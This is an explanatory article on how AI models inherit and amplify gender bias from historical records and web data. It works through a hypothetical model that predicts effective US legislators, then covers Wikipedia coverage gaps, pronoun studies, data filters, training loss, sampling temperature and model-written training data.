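# How AI Models Inherit Bias from Historical and Internet Data: The Case of Predicting Effective Legislators

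## What does it mean for a model to inherit a bias?

An inherited bias is a skew in an AI model's output that comes from a skew in its training data. Suppose a political party wants help choosing candidates for the US Congress. A developer trains a model on the records of people who have served there, most of them men, to distinguish members who did the job well from those who did not. The party then enters the details of two newcomers, a woman and a man, and the man gets the higher score. The party cannot tell from the score alone whether he is better prepared or whether the score partly reflects the long period in which parties and voters kept women out of office.

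### What the model learns from

A predictive model is a rule that a computer works out from examples. It takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown, in the present or the future. The *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, counts deciding whether a social media account belongs to a bot as prediction. It divides the work into stages. First, people measure the world by reducing it to rows and columns. An algorithm then finds patterns in the table and stores them, usually as numbers called weights or parameters. Finally, people apply the model to new cases and act on the results, which changes the world that the next table will describe. For example, the candidates a party backs this year supply the officeholders in the next decade's data.

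A model's training corpus is the collection of records, text or images from which it learns. For the legislator model, this could be a table with one row for each member in each two-year Congress. The features are the columns that describe the member, such as age, party, earlier career, years in office and sex. This information is easy to find. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) reports that 47% of senators and 31% of representatives have practised law, and that 70% of representatives had held elected office before entering the House.

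One more column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Congress doesn't record how well members do their jobs, so someone has to create a measure. Political scientists developed the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which tracks how far a member's sponsored bills advance. A developer might use re-election or journalists' rankings instead, which would produce a different model. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider this choice especially critical because any slant in the label's definition will pull the predictions away from the quality people meant to measure. For example, if an employer defines a good employee by performance reviews, the model will learn to predict what managers write in reviews, including their prejudices.

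A base rate is how common something is in a group before anyone knows anything about the individual. Women's share of past members is easy to confuse with the share of those women who were effective, but these are different base rates. Suppose a table of 1,000 past members includes 35 women, and a label marks 14 of the women and 386 of the men as effective. Women make up 3.5% of the members, but the rate of effectiveness is 40% for both women and men, so a model that fits the table accurately would not score women lower on average. The small number of women does not by itself produce a penalty, but it does make the estimate for women less reliable. Reclassifying one woman changes the women's rate by almost three percentage points, while reclassifying one man changes the men's rate by about a tenth of a point.

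Suppose the developer changes the label to "won a seat" and adds rows for people who never held one. Far fewer women than men have won seats, so sex predicts the new label, and women's scores fall. The scores now measure how closely a person resembles past officeholders rather than how skilled they are at legislating.

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a training corpus, an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, rather than a table with a row for each legislator and a column for success. In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the words before it. The word that actually comes next serves as the label. Where a journalist wrote that a senator straightened his tie, "his" is the label at that point in the sentence. Further training, known as post-training, then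 shapes how the model responds to people's questions.

A skew is easier to trace in the table model, because its developer picked a label and can defend the choice. Nobody picked a definition of legislative skill for the language model, whose answer about who would be effective draws on biographies, news reports, fiction and forum threads that people wrote for other purposes. The table model's developer can also delete the column for sex, though this may achieve little because other columns serve as proxies, meaning features that carry information about another feature. Party is one such proxy. Radcliffe (2026), in *Women were among the biggest winners of 2026. What happens next?*, reports a projection of at least 111 Democratic women in the next House of Representatives against 17 Republican women. Running text has no column for sex to delete, since first names, pronouns and turns of phrase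 throughout the corpus carry that information.

### How many women the records contain

Congress first met in 1789 and had no women until Jeannette Rankin of Montana joined in 1917 (Manning and Brudnick, 2022, *Women in Congress*). *All Congress*, a page from Rutgers University's Center for American Women and Politics, lists 442 women who have served as voting members to date. The Congressional Research Service counts 12,585 people who had served by mid-2025, so women make up about 3.5% of everyone who has ever held a seat. The Center's own figure is 3.3%, which is consistent with double-counting the 689 people who served in both chambers.

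The present is very different. Political Wire's *Record Number of Women Will Serve in the Next Congress* (2026), quoting CNN after the November elections, reports that 159 women will serve in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, seven more than serve now. For the years between, the Congressional Research Service has counts from the 1980s and 1990s, and the Pew Research Center counted 104 women among the voting members at the start of the 2015 Congress.

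| Members in the corpus | Women | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has served since 1789 | 442 | 3.5% |
| Congress of 1985–86 | 25 | about 5% |
| Congress of 1995–96 | 59 | about 11% |
| Start of the 2015 Congress | 104 | about 19% |
| November 2026 | 152 | about 28% |
| From January 2027 | 159 | about 30% |

A developer who trains a model on the whole history of Congress and one who trains on only the past decade use very different data, though both could fairly call their data the record of Congress.

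Other countries' parliaments have, on average, about the same share of women as Congress. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Women’s representation in parliament sees sluggish gains* (2026) reports that women held 27.5% of seats worldwide on 1 January 2026, up from 27.2% a year earlier, the slowest growth since 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Statistics on Women in National Governments Around the World* (2026) puts the figure at 27.4% three months later, compared with 16.6% in 2006. The share varies widely between countries, and women hold at least half the seats in eight of them, including Rwanda, Mexico and Bolivia. A model trained only on those eight parliaments would learn a higher base rate of women among legislators.

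### Three things people call bias

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mostly avoid the word "bias" in the social sense because disciplines understand it differently, which confuses readers. The word is hard to replace, but at least three of its meanings need to be distinguished.

One source of inherited bias is a skewed sample, which misdescribes the world in which people will use the model because it leaves out some cases or gives others too much weight. If a developer trains a model on the Congress of 1985–86 and a party applies it to candidates for 2028, women make up 5% of the corpus but about 30% of the body those candidates hope to join. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Historical bias in AI systems* (2020) reserves the term "historical bias" for data that no longer match present conditions. Its example is a fictional company that screens 20 men and 20 women as customers, with income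 as an important criterion, while the pay gap between the sexes is shrinking. The system rejects three women because of outdated figures when it uses data from 2015, and two when it uses data from 2017. With data from 2019, it rejects one woman and one man because there are too few data to support good decisions. Similarly, a developer who trains the legislator model only on recent Congresses has more current data but less of it.

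Statisticians use "bias" in a narrower sense that is also relevant here and need not involve social groups. They call an estimate biased if it differs from the true value on average, as when a shop's predicted delivery times always run a few hours early.

A model can also inherit bias from wrong labels, a problem closely related to the skewed sample. *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Peters, 2022) describes hiring software that learns from the decisions of recruiters who have consistently marked down CVs with degrees from women's colleges. The software then marks down those CVs too, even if no recruiter ever stated such a rule. The equivalent for Congress would be a model trained on rankings by journalists who gave women less credit than men for the same bills.

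In a second sense, a model can inherit bias from records that contain no mistakes. A complete and accurate roll of Congress lists no women before 1917, and most women in the United States could not vote until the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920. The roll reflects a world that discrimination helped to shape. Peters treats this as a separate route to unequal treatment because it remains after a developer has fixed both the sample and the labels. The roll alone doesn't show how much of the imbalance comes from discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, discussing lopsided occupations in the United States, list as possible contributors a history of explicit discrimination, stereotypes, and differences in how some characteristics are distributed between women and men.

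In the remaining, moral sense, a bias is a judgement that treats people wrongly. The party strikes a woman from its shortlist because her score is lower than that of a man with the same experience and record in a state legislature. She has a complaint against the party whether the score came from a poor sample, a faithful one, or the prejudice of the person who wrote the software.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum define this moral meaning of bias in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*. In the loosest sense, they observe, bias is just "slant", so a shopper who avoids damaged fruit is biased. They reserve the word for computer systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A random glitch that lowers one applicant's credit rating is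 unfair but not systematic, because it could have happened to anyone. In the Gulf War of 1991, a software error made Patriot missiles less accurate the longer they ran, and at least 28 Americans died in Dhahran as a result. That error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it did not unfairly discriminate against anyone.

Friedman and Nissenbaum consider discrimination unfair when its grounds are unreasonable or inappropriate. By this test, an automated credit adviser may turn down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, but it may not mark down people with ethnic surnames. Real cases are often harder to judge. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents.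 Amazon replied that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the effect still matters because of the country's history of segregation. Few people would have minded if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. On this view, judging whether a disparity is wrong requires knowing which group it disadvantages and how that group has been treated in the past, as well as how large the disparity is.

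The term "inherited bias" describes where a skew comes from and leaves open whether the skew is morally wrong. A historian's model that guesses that an unnamed member of Congress from 1850 was a man has inherited a skew from the roll of Congress, but the guess is correct and harms nobody. A party that used a model with the same skew to select candidates could prevent a woman from starting a political career.

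The 1996 paper also contains an early statement of the idea of inheritance. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined 17 computer systems in fields including banking, medicine and law, and sorted the biases they found by origin. Technical bias comes from a system's technical limits. Airline booking systems of the 1980s displayed only two to five flights on a screen, and travel agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so a slight bias in the ranking could ruin a competitor. A candidate-selection tool that displays only its top five names would have the same weakness. Emergent bias appears after a system is in use, as the population or its values change. A tool from 1985 that a party still relied on today would be a fair example.

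Their remaining category, preexisting bias, comes from "social institutions, practices, and attitudes" that exist independently of the system and usually before it. It may enter through an individual with a say in the design or from society at large, even when everyone has good intentions. To illustrate it, they imagine a loan program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods because its clients or designers want to avoid certain kinds of people. In that example, a person decides what the program should count against an applicant, but a model that learns from examples can be biased without anyone making that decision. The legislator model can score women lower even if nobody at the party thinks poorly of them or writes code about them, because it learns its weights from the corpus, including any bias that earlier generations left there.

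## How does past prejudice get into text and images from the internet?

Text about politicians is shaped by many people's choices before it reaches a language model's training corpus. Parties and voters decide who can hold office. Journalists, biographers and encyclopedia editors choose which officeholders to write about and what words to use. Someone puts the result online, and a developer then runs software that removes part of it. Prejudice can influence any of these choices, and even those made without ill will can favour one group.

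### Who held the role, and who got a biography

Text about a job mostly describes the people who have held it. Women hold about 28% of the seats in Congress, so even an unprejudiced reporter covering Congress will write mostly about men.

Wikipedia makes it easy to measure who gets written about, and developers often train models on it. On 20 June 2026, 435,186 of the English edition's 2,135,812 biographies were about women, or 20.38%, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who write missing articles about women. The share was 15.53% in October 2014, the year before the group formed. It rises slowly because editors add few biographies each year compared with the number that already exist. Women account for about 28% of the biographies added in recent years, and while that holds, their share of the total cannot pass 28%. Even if half of the roughly 64,000 biographies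 added each year were about women, their share of the total would take about six years to reach 25%.

Among younger people, most of the gap comes from sport. Women make up 24.5% of the biographies of living people born in the 1990s, but 50.5% when athletes are excluded. Athletes make up about 85% of that group, and most of them are men. For people born in the 1940s, excluding athletes raises women's share much less, from 19.3% to 22.7%.

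Women had fewer chances to become notable, so an even split is not an obvious target for an encyclopedia of notable people. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, based a ​benchmark on Wikipedia editors' lists of the most important topics. Women are 8.2% of the people on a list of 1,000 topics, 10.2% on a list of 10,000 and 16.8% on a list of 50,000. Koren extended that curve and estimated that an encyclopedia with two million biographies should have a little over 25% women, when the actual figure was 19%. Koren calls the exercise "pseudo-scientific", and it is partly circular, because the editors rely on existing histories and a woman whom earlier historians ignored is therefore missing from the benchmark too. The trend across the lists is more informative than the final estimate, and it shows that text becomes more male as the bar for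 getting a mention rises.

In a few fields the gap has reversed. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 2,104 women and 3,721 men on the biology faculties of leading US research universities. Until 2018, the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. Among the professors with biographies, the women had fewer publications and shorter careers, which suggests that men now need a stronger record to get an article. A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found a similar advantage for women in science and technology but no difference in other subjects. A Wikipedia download from 2014 therefore has too few women biologists relative to the profession, while one from 2024 has too many.

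### Who did the writing, and which words they chose

Fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's editors worldwide are women, according to *Gender gap*, a page from Wikimedia Norge, the Norwegian association that supports the encyclopedia. Research by Francesca Tripodi, reported in Fortune (2021), showed that editors nominate women's biographies for deletion more often than men's.

It is harder to show that the sex of the editors causes the gap in the articles. In the biology study, editors affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of the 163 biographies of women that appeared after 2015. Because the project accepts volunteers of any gender, this is some evidence that writers' goals affect who gets covered, but it doesn't show that their gender does.

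Writers also make small wording choices that they may not notice. During the 2016 campaign, Americans had months to get used to the idea that Hillary Clinton might be their next president. *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events* (von der Malsburg, Poppels and Levy, 2020) used the campaign to test whether people's language matched their expectations. The researchers recruited 24,863 US citizens online, in twelve rounds between June 2016 and January 2017, and gave each person one of three tasks. Some estimated each candidate's chance of winning. Others finished a passage about the next president that broke off just before a pronoun would naturally appear. The rest read a passage one word at a time, pressing a key for each new word, so that the researchers could time their reading.

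For most of the campaign, the average participant thought a woman was more likely than not to win, but participants' pronouns did not reflect this. *'She' goes missing from presidential language*, an MIT news release (Trafton, 2020), reports that early in the study, more than 25% of the participants who used a pronoun wrote "he", fewer than 10% wrote "she" and around half wrote "they". As Clinton's chances seemed to improve, "they" rose to about 60%, while "she" did not rise. In the reading task, people took about three-tenths of a second longer when the passage used "she" than when it used "he". The delay was about the same when a passage called the same person "he" in one sentence and "she" in the next.

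Because each participant did only one task, the 2016 experiment compares groups and cannot show that a particular person expected Clinton to win but wrote "he" anyway. Still, the pattern held across parties, ages and both sexes, including among Democrats, most of whom expected her to win. Some people may use "he" for anyone whose sex they don't know, but the researchers concluded that this could not account for the whole result.

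Vigly, Boyce and colleagues (2025) closed the gap in the original study's design with a follow-up of the same title, *Implicit gender bias in linguistic descriptions for expected events*. They asked 2,552 people to make a forecast and complete a language task, either before or after the 2024 election. Before the vote, participants gave Kamala Harris and Donald Trump about equal chances of winning. Those who used a pronoun for the next president wrote "they" 64% of the time, "he" 22% and "she" 14%.

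People avoid "she" less once a woman has the job. In Britain, where Theresa May was already prime minister and the favourite in the 2017 election, von der Malsburg and colleagues found that about 25% of the pronouns were "she" before the vote and almost none were "he". Afterwards, "she" rose to 47%. Poppels, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Bias against “she” pronouns can be rapidly overcome by changing event expectations*, studied the US vice-presidency in 2020 with 1,611 participants. Before the vote, "she" was much rarer than "he", even though people expected Harris to win. Within days of the result, "she" was slightly more common than "he". This change helps a model that trains on new text, but a corpus also keeps articles from before 2021, when every sitting US vice-president had been a man.

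People may also underuse "she" when writing about jobs other than high office. Trafton quotes Roger Levy on a study, then in progress, in which people thought a baker was equally likely to be a man or a woman but were twice as likely to write "he" as "she" when completing a text about a baker. If people do the same in ordinary writing, a corpus can make an occupation look more male than the corpus's writers believe it is.

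### What people leave out

Reporting bias is people's tendency to write about the unusual and leave out the ordinary. A reporter will describe a senator who brings a live chicken to a hearing, but not the senators who bring notes. Someone who knew Congress only from the news would overestimate how common such unusual behavior is.

When reporters treat a male senator as the ordinary case, reporting bias can skew a word count in the opposite direction from the pronoun experiments. Suppose a newspaper mentions each of 100 senators 100 times, and 25 of them are women. Its reporters add "woman" or "female" to one in ten mentions of the women, and "male" to one in a hundred mentions of the men. The newspaper will then contain 250 references to a "woman" or "female" senator and 75 to a "male" one, so anyone who counted those phrases would conclude that most senators are women. Counting "he" and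 "she" in the same articles would give roughly the right answer, because English pronouns reveal a known person's sex even when reporters don't consider it worth mentioning.

Reporting bias also affects what text contains about a person's work. A legislator who spends a year getting the wording of a water bill right may receive no news coverage, while the first woman on a committee gets a story about being the first. A model could learn much more from such coverage about her sex than about her bills.

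### What people put online

The web is also an uneven sample of what people write. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found 10.3 million websites in it with a page describing their creators. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most sites with an identifiable country were from the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the study covered only pages in English. Many people have no business to advertise or portfolio to show, so they have less reason to build a website.

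Pictures go through a similar selection. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studies age because, unlike warmth or competence, it has a true value that researchers can look up. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a consistent age gap online would need another explanation.

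They analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The largest set came from Google searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" or "neighbour", and three people judged the sex and age band of each face. Women looked younger than men by about a third of an age band on Google and by 0.7 of a band on Wikipedia. Since people can misjudge age from photographs, the researchers also used dated pictures of celebrities whose birthdays are public. The women were 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google's images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. In one collection of YouTube videos, 33% of the women and 20% of the men counted as young.

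The comparison with the census is coarser than these figures because the government publishes separate ages for women and men only for five broad industries, not for each occupation. The researchers therefore matched 867 of their categories to occupations and averaged them by industry. In sales, women were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but Google's images showed men as older. The same reversal appeared in production and services. In management, the age gap in the images was larger than the real gap in any of those years. The gap also tended to be wider for occupations with higher status and higher pay, but both correlations were weak, at about 0.1.

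Guilbeault and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in nine language models. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured how close each of the 3,495 categories was to words and sentences about women or men, and about youth or age. Their main example was GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In this model, a category's association with men and its association with age had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. "Elected official" was among the categories with the oldest and most male associations. The other eight models, including the much later GPT-4, showed the same tendency. In the census, by contrast, the share of women in an occupation does not correlate with the median age of its workers.

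To find out whether the pictures affect people, the researchers ran an experiment that 459 Americans completed. A control group searched Google for pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. The other participants searched for pictures of the occupations themselves and uploaded one for each before estimating the ages. For the same occupation, those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated an average age 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

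That number overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload and had opinions before they started. People in the control group who thought of an occupation as mostly female already guessed an age 2.15 years younger. Seeing the pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years. Control participants also recommended hiring younger people for the occupations they associated with women.

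In the last part of the study, in June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for applicants with a typically female or male name. They had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women. The difference was small. Each additional year raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, which adds up to less than one point over twenty years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

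### Why one study finds a distortion and another a mirror

In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (2026), Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova measured the share of women in Google's image results for legislatures. In August 2023 they searched for the names of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, each followed by the word "person", in the country's main language. They used software to classify the faces in the first 75 results of each search by gender. Women made up 29.2% of the people in results for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, when women held 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. Countries with more women in parliament generally had more women in their image results.

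Women's share of the images matches their share of seats closely on average, but less closely in individual chambers. It was significantly lower in 20 chambers, including the US Senate, where the gap was 5.8 percentage points. It was significantly higher in 21, and the rest, including the US House, showed no clear difference. A second audit in March 2024 covered 11 countries and 152,098 images. It found that each additional percentage point of women in a chamber was associated with only half a point more in the images, compared with the full point expected if the images matched the chambers exactly.

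These results do not contradict those of Guilbeault and colleagues, because a search engine could show the right number of women and still show them too young. Rohrbach and colleagues counted the women in the pictures but did not measure their ages. Researchers could easily test this by comparing how old the women look in search images of each parliament with the ages of its actual female members, whose birth dates are public.

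The kind of search probably matters too. A search for a named parliament should bring up many photographs of its members, and a photographer who takes a picture of the whole chamber cannot easily change the proportion of women in it. A search for "doctor" can return stock photographs and advertisements, in which someone chose a model to look like a doctor. If this explanation is right, a corpus should be more accurate about who sits in the US House than about what "a politician" looks like. An AI model that helps a party compare newcomers could draw on both kinds of information.

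Whether Google's pictures of parliaments are a "mirror" also depends on what they are compared with. They show just over half as many women as the population would predict, but almost as many as women's share of seats would predict. Rohrbach and colleagues report both comparisons and leave open whether a search engine should correct an imbalance that exists in the chamber.

In an experiment, 607 people in the United States and Britain saw a made-up page of image search results with either equal numbers of women and men or one woman for every nine men, far fewer women than in Google's actual results. Those who saw the skewed page underestimated women's share of the lower house by 10.9 percentage points on average, while those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right. People who made lower estimates also tended to rate women as less electable. A second experiment with 781 Americans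 gave similar results. An image search that tracks the real share of seats probably wouldn't mislead people this badly, but a source that exaggerated the imbalance could discourage parties from choosing women, which would leave fewer women in the next decade's records.

### What survives the filters

Developers discard much of what they download. Some of their filters remove abuse or pornography, and others remove text the developers consider poor. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt ten filters used for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA, some to judge quality and some to detect English, and ran them on pages from their 10.3 million websites.

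One set of rules, written for a model called Gopher, checks features such as page length, repetition and the number of symbols. It removed 47% of pages from sites in a cluster that the researchers labelled "fashion, women", the highest rate of any topic, and 19% of pages from sites about law, although none of the rules refers to women. Among pages by individuals, it removed 42% of those by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. When the researchers read a sample of pages from heavily filtered topics, those with low scores for English often consisted of product names and specifications, with much of the original content in pictures. The researchers did not record the sex of the people who wrote the pages, so their figures show that a neutral-looking rule can remove a larger share of pages on a subject associated with women, but they do not show that it removes more writing by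 women.

Other filters keep text that resembles a sample the developer considers good, often Wikipedia. Wikipedia, which also supplies articles for the corpus, therefore helps determine which other pages get in. Lucy and colleagues did not test whether Wikipedia's shortage of women's biographies affects this selection.

Filters for offensive content depend more directly on words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two lists of forbidden words and two models trained to recognise abuse on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Across these four filters and three safety systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, sentences about women, transgender people and Central Americans were flagged disproportionately.

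The starkest results come from a list of sexual vocabulary that developers used in preparing C4, a widely used corpus. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences with transgender terms, 48.5% of those with cisgender terms (terms for people who are not transgender), and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. The researchers calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates don't measure how much of all web text the list would delete. Results also varied widely by filter. On the same sentences about Central Americans, one of the trained models flagged 8.1% and the other 0.4%. A list of slurs flagged transgender terms slightly less often than cisgender ones.

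A word list can't tell abuse from a discussion of abuse, or pornography from sex education. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The true rate of unnecessary deletions may be lower, since the researchers picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. One flagged sentence that the students would have kept describes how people in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang about sex.

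## How does training turn patterns in the data into predictions?

Pretraining begins once the developer has filtered the data into a fixed corpus. The model starts with random weights, so its first predictions of the next word are useless. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually comes next more likely in that context, and it repeats this step across the whole corpus. This procedure carries a skew from the corpus into the model's output, even though no step refers to women, men or politics. The way people then use the model can make the skew larger.

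### Why the lowest loss reproduces the skew

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the text. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

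Take an invented corpus in which the words "the senator said that" always come before a pronoun, "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20%. Call the model's probability for "he" q, which leaves 1 − q for "she". The average loss on that pronoun is then

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

| Model's probability for "he" (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 |
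| 0.99 | 0.929 |

The slope of this curve is −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = 0.8. Training moves q toward this value. Each "he" in the corpus raises the model's score for "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each "she" lowers it by an amount proportional to q. At q = 0.5 these amounts are equal, but "he" appears four times as often, so q rises. At q = 0.8 each "she" lowers the score four times as much as each "he" raises it, which exactly offsets the difference in frequency, so q stops changing.

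A model that gave both pronouns an even chance would have a loss of 0.69, and further training would push it away from that split. The loss doesn't depend on why "he" is so common. q can end up at 0.8 because most senators in the corpus are men, or because half are women but reporters write "he" for any senator whose sex they don't know.

The 80% figure applies only where the text gives no other clue. After "the senator put on her glasses and said that", a good model predicts "she" with near certainty, because "she" nearly always follows such wording in the corpus. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the frequencies in each context, and a context can contain a lot of information about a particular senator.

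### How 80% becomes 100%

Amplification means that the output is more skewed than the data. A model with q = 0.8 has not amplified anything yet, but someone still has to decide how the system uses that probability to pick a word.

If a model gives "he" a probability of 80% and the system always picks the most likely word, it writes "he" every time. If the system instead draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes "he" 80% of the time. Most chatbots have a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the system favors the more likely words. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. After rescaling, the system writes "he" about 94% of the time. At a temperature of 2, it would write "he" about 67% of the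 time.

Amplification can look like good performance. If "he" is the correct answer 80% of the time, a system that always guesses "he" is right 80% of the time. A system that guesses "he" at random 80% of the time and "she" otherwise is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer who counts correct answers will therefore prefer the system that always guesses "he".

Image models can also exaggerate the skew in their training data, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Men Also Like Shopping*, an early and influential study. They trained a model to look at a photograph and name both the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but the model labeled the cook as a man in only 16% of new ones. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88% in the training photographs to 100% in the model's labels. Across 212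 activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by about 7 points where one sex already dominated strongly, though fewer than half of the activities showed any growth.

Zhao and colleagues used a model that predicts its labels jointly, so that one label counts as evidence for another. This helps when a picture is unclear. For example, a blurry tool in a kitchen is probably a spatula. But if most of the people in the training photographs of kitchens are women, a blurry person in a kitchen is also probably a woman, and a model that must give a single answer will label nearly all the blurry people in kitchens "woman".

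### Weak clues that add up

Some of this growth is unavoidable if a classifier is to be as accurate as possible. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how the most accurate classifier behaves when its features are only weakly informative. If three-quarters of cases belong to one class and the features separate the classes by only half a standard deviation, that classifier puts about 99% of cases in the larger class, because the base rate is more informative than anything it can observe about the individual. Any change that made its output less lopsided would also make it wrong more often.

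Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that does not improve accuracy and can arise even when the classes are balanced. For example, a model might read biographies with the names and pronouns removed, half of them about women, and guess whether each describes a man or a woman. A few clues are strong, such as membership of a women's college alumni group. A couple of hundred others, such as golf, military service or a partnership in a law firm, are each only slightly more common among men. If the model gives every weak clue a little too much weight, the errors all push its guesses towards "man". It then labels a woman who plays golf and served in the navy as a man, and it labels more people as men than the biographies actually describe.

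The researchers demonstrated this with artificial data, where they knew how much weight each clue deserved. With few examples, the standard training method gave the weak clues too much weight, and the model then overpredicted whichever class more of the weak clues pointed to. The excess shrank as they increased the number of training examples from 100 to 500 and 1,000. They also saw the pattern in real data. In an image model that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not, they removed 95% of the bias in the predictions by selecting which internal features to keep.

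A language model trains on enough text to see many examples of common words. The legislator model has far fewer examples to learn from. One Congress has only 535 voting members, yet a developer can easily collect more than a hundred facts about each of them.

### When the comparison is unfair

Measuring how much a model amplifies bias requires comparing its output with comparable training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that much of the amplification researchers report in image generators comes from a mismatch between the data and output being compared.

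The researchers studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, because its training pictures and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to classify the faces as female or male. They did the same for training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. They measured amplification as how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training pictures were. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the distance from 50% grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts.

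However, captions often mention a person's sex when it is unexpected, as when a newspaper writes "woman senator" but rarely "male senator". In the training data, 68% of pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the mechanic's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned sex, so the generated images should be compared with training pictures whose captions don't mention it either. Among those pictures, women were 10% of the engineers, the same share as in the generated images, so the amplification disappears.

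| What the researchers compared with the generated images | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't mention sex | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

Similar wording matters because the same word can refer to different people. In a random caption, "president" might refer to the head of a local business association, but the model treated "a photo of the face of a president" as referring to a head of state, often an American one.

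This accounts for most of the measured growth but not all of it. The remaining growth averages 4.35 points, and for two of the four prompts the gap is too large to put down to chance. The figure of 0.68 also understates the amplification, because many captions state the person's sex and the model follows the caption. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that left it out, the amplification was 2.05 points.

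The objection gives a different explanation for the skew, but someone who types "engineer" still gets nine men for every woman. If the model is faithfully reproducing one kind of caption, a developer who wants different pictures should look at how people write captions as well as at the training method. Users' wording also affects the results, since "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

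### What happens when models learn from model-written text

People publish some of the amplified output online, and developers collect it with the rest of the web as training data. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote for that purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that synthetic text overrepresents whatever was already common, so a model trained on it can learn a "caricatured version" of the biases of the model that wrote it, and the next round of training then builds on that version.

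In the senator example, this could happen quickly. If a model generates text at a temperature of 0.5 and the next model learns only from that text, the share of "he" rises from 80% to 94% in one round and to 99.6% in the next. If half of each new corpus is still human writing with 80% "he", the share that each new model learns rises to 87% and then levels off at about 89%. At a temperature of 1, the share stays near 80% apart from random drift. The risk of amplifying the bias therefore depends heavily on how people generate the text and how much human writing they keep.

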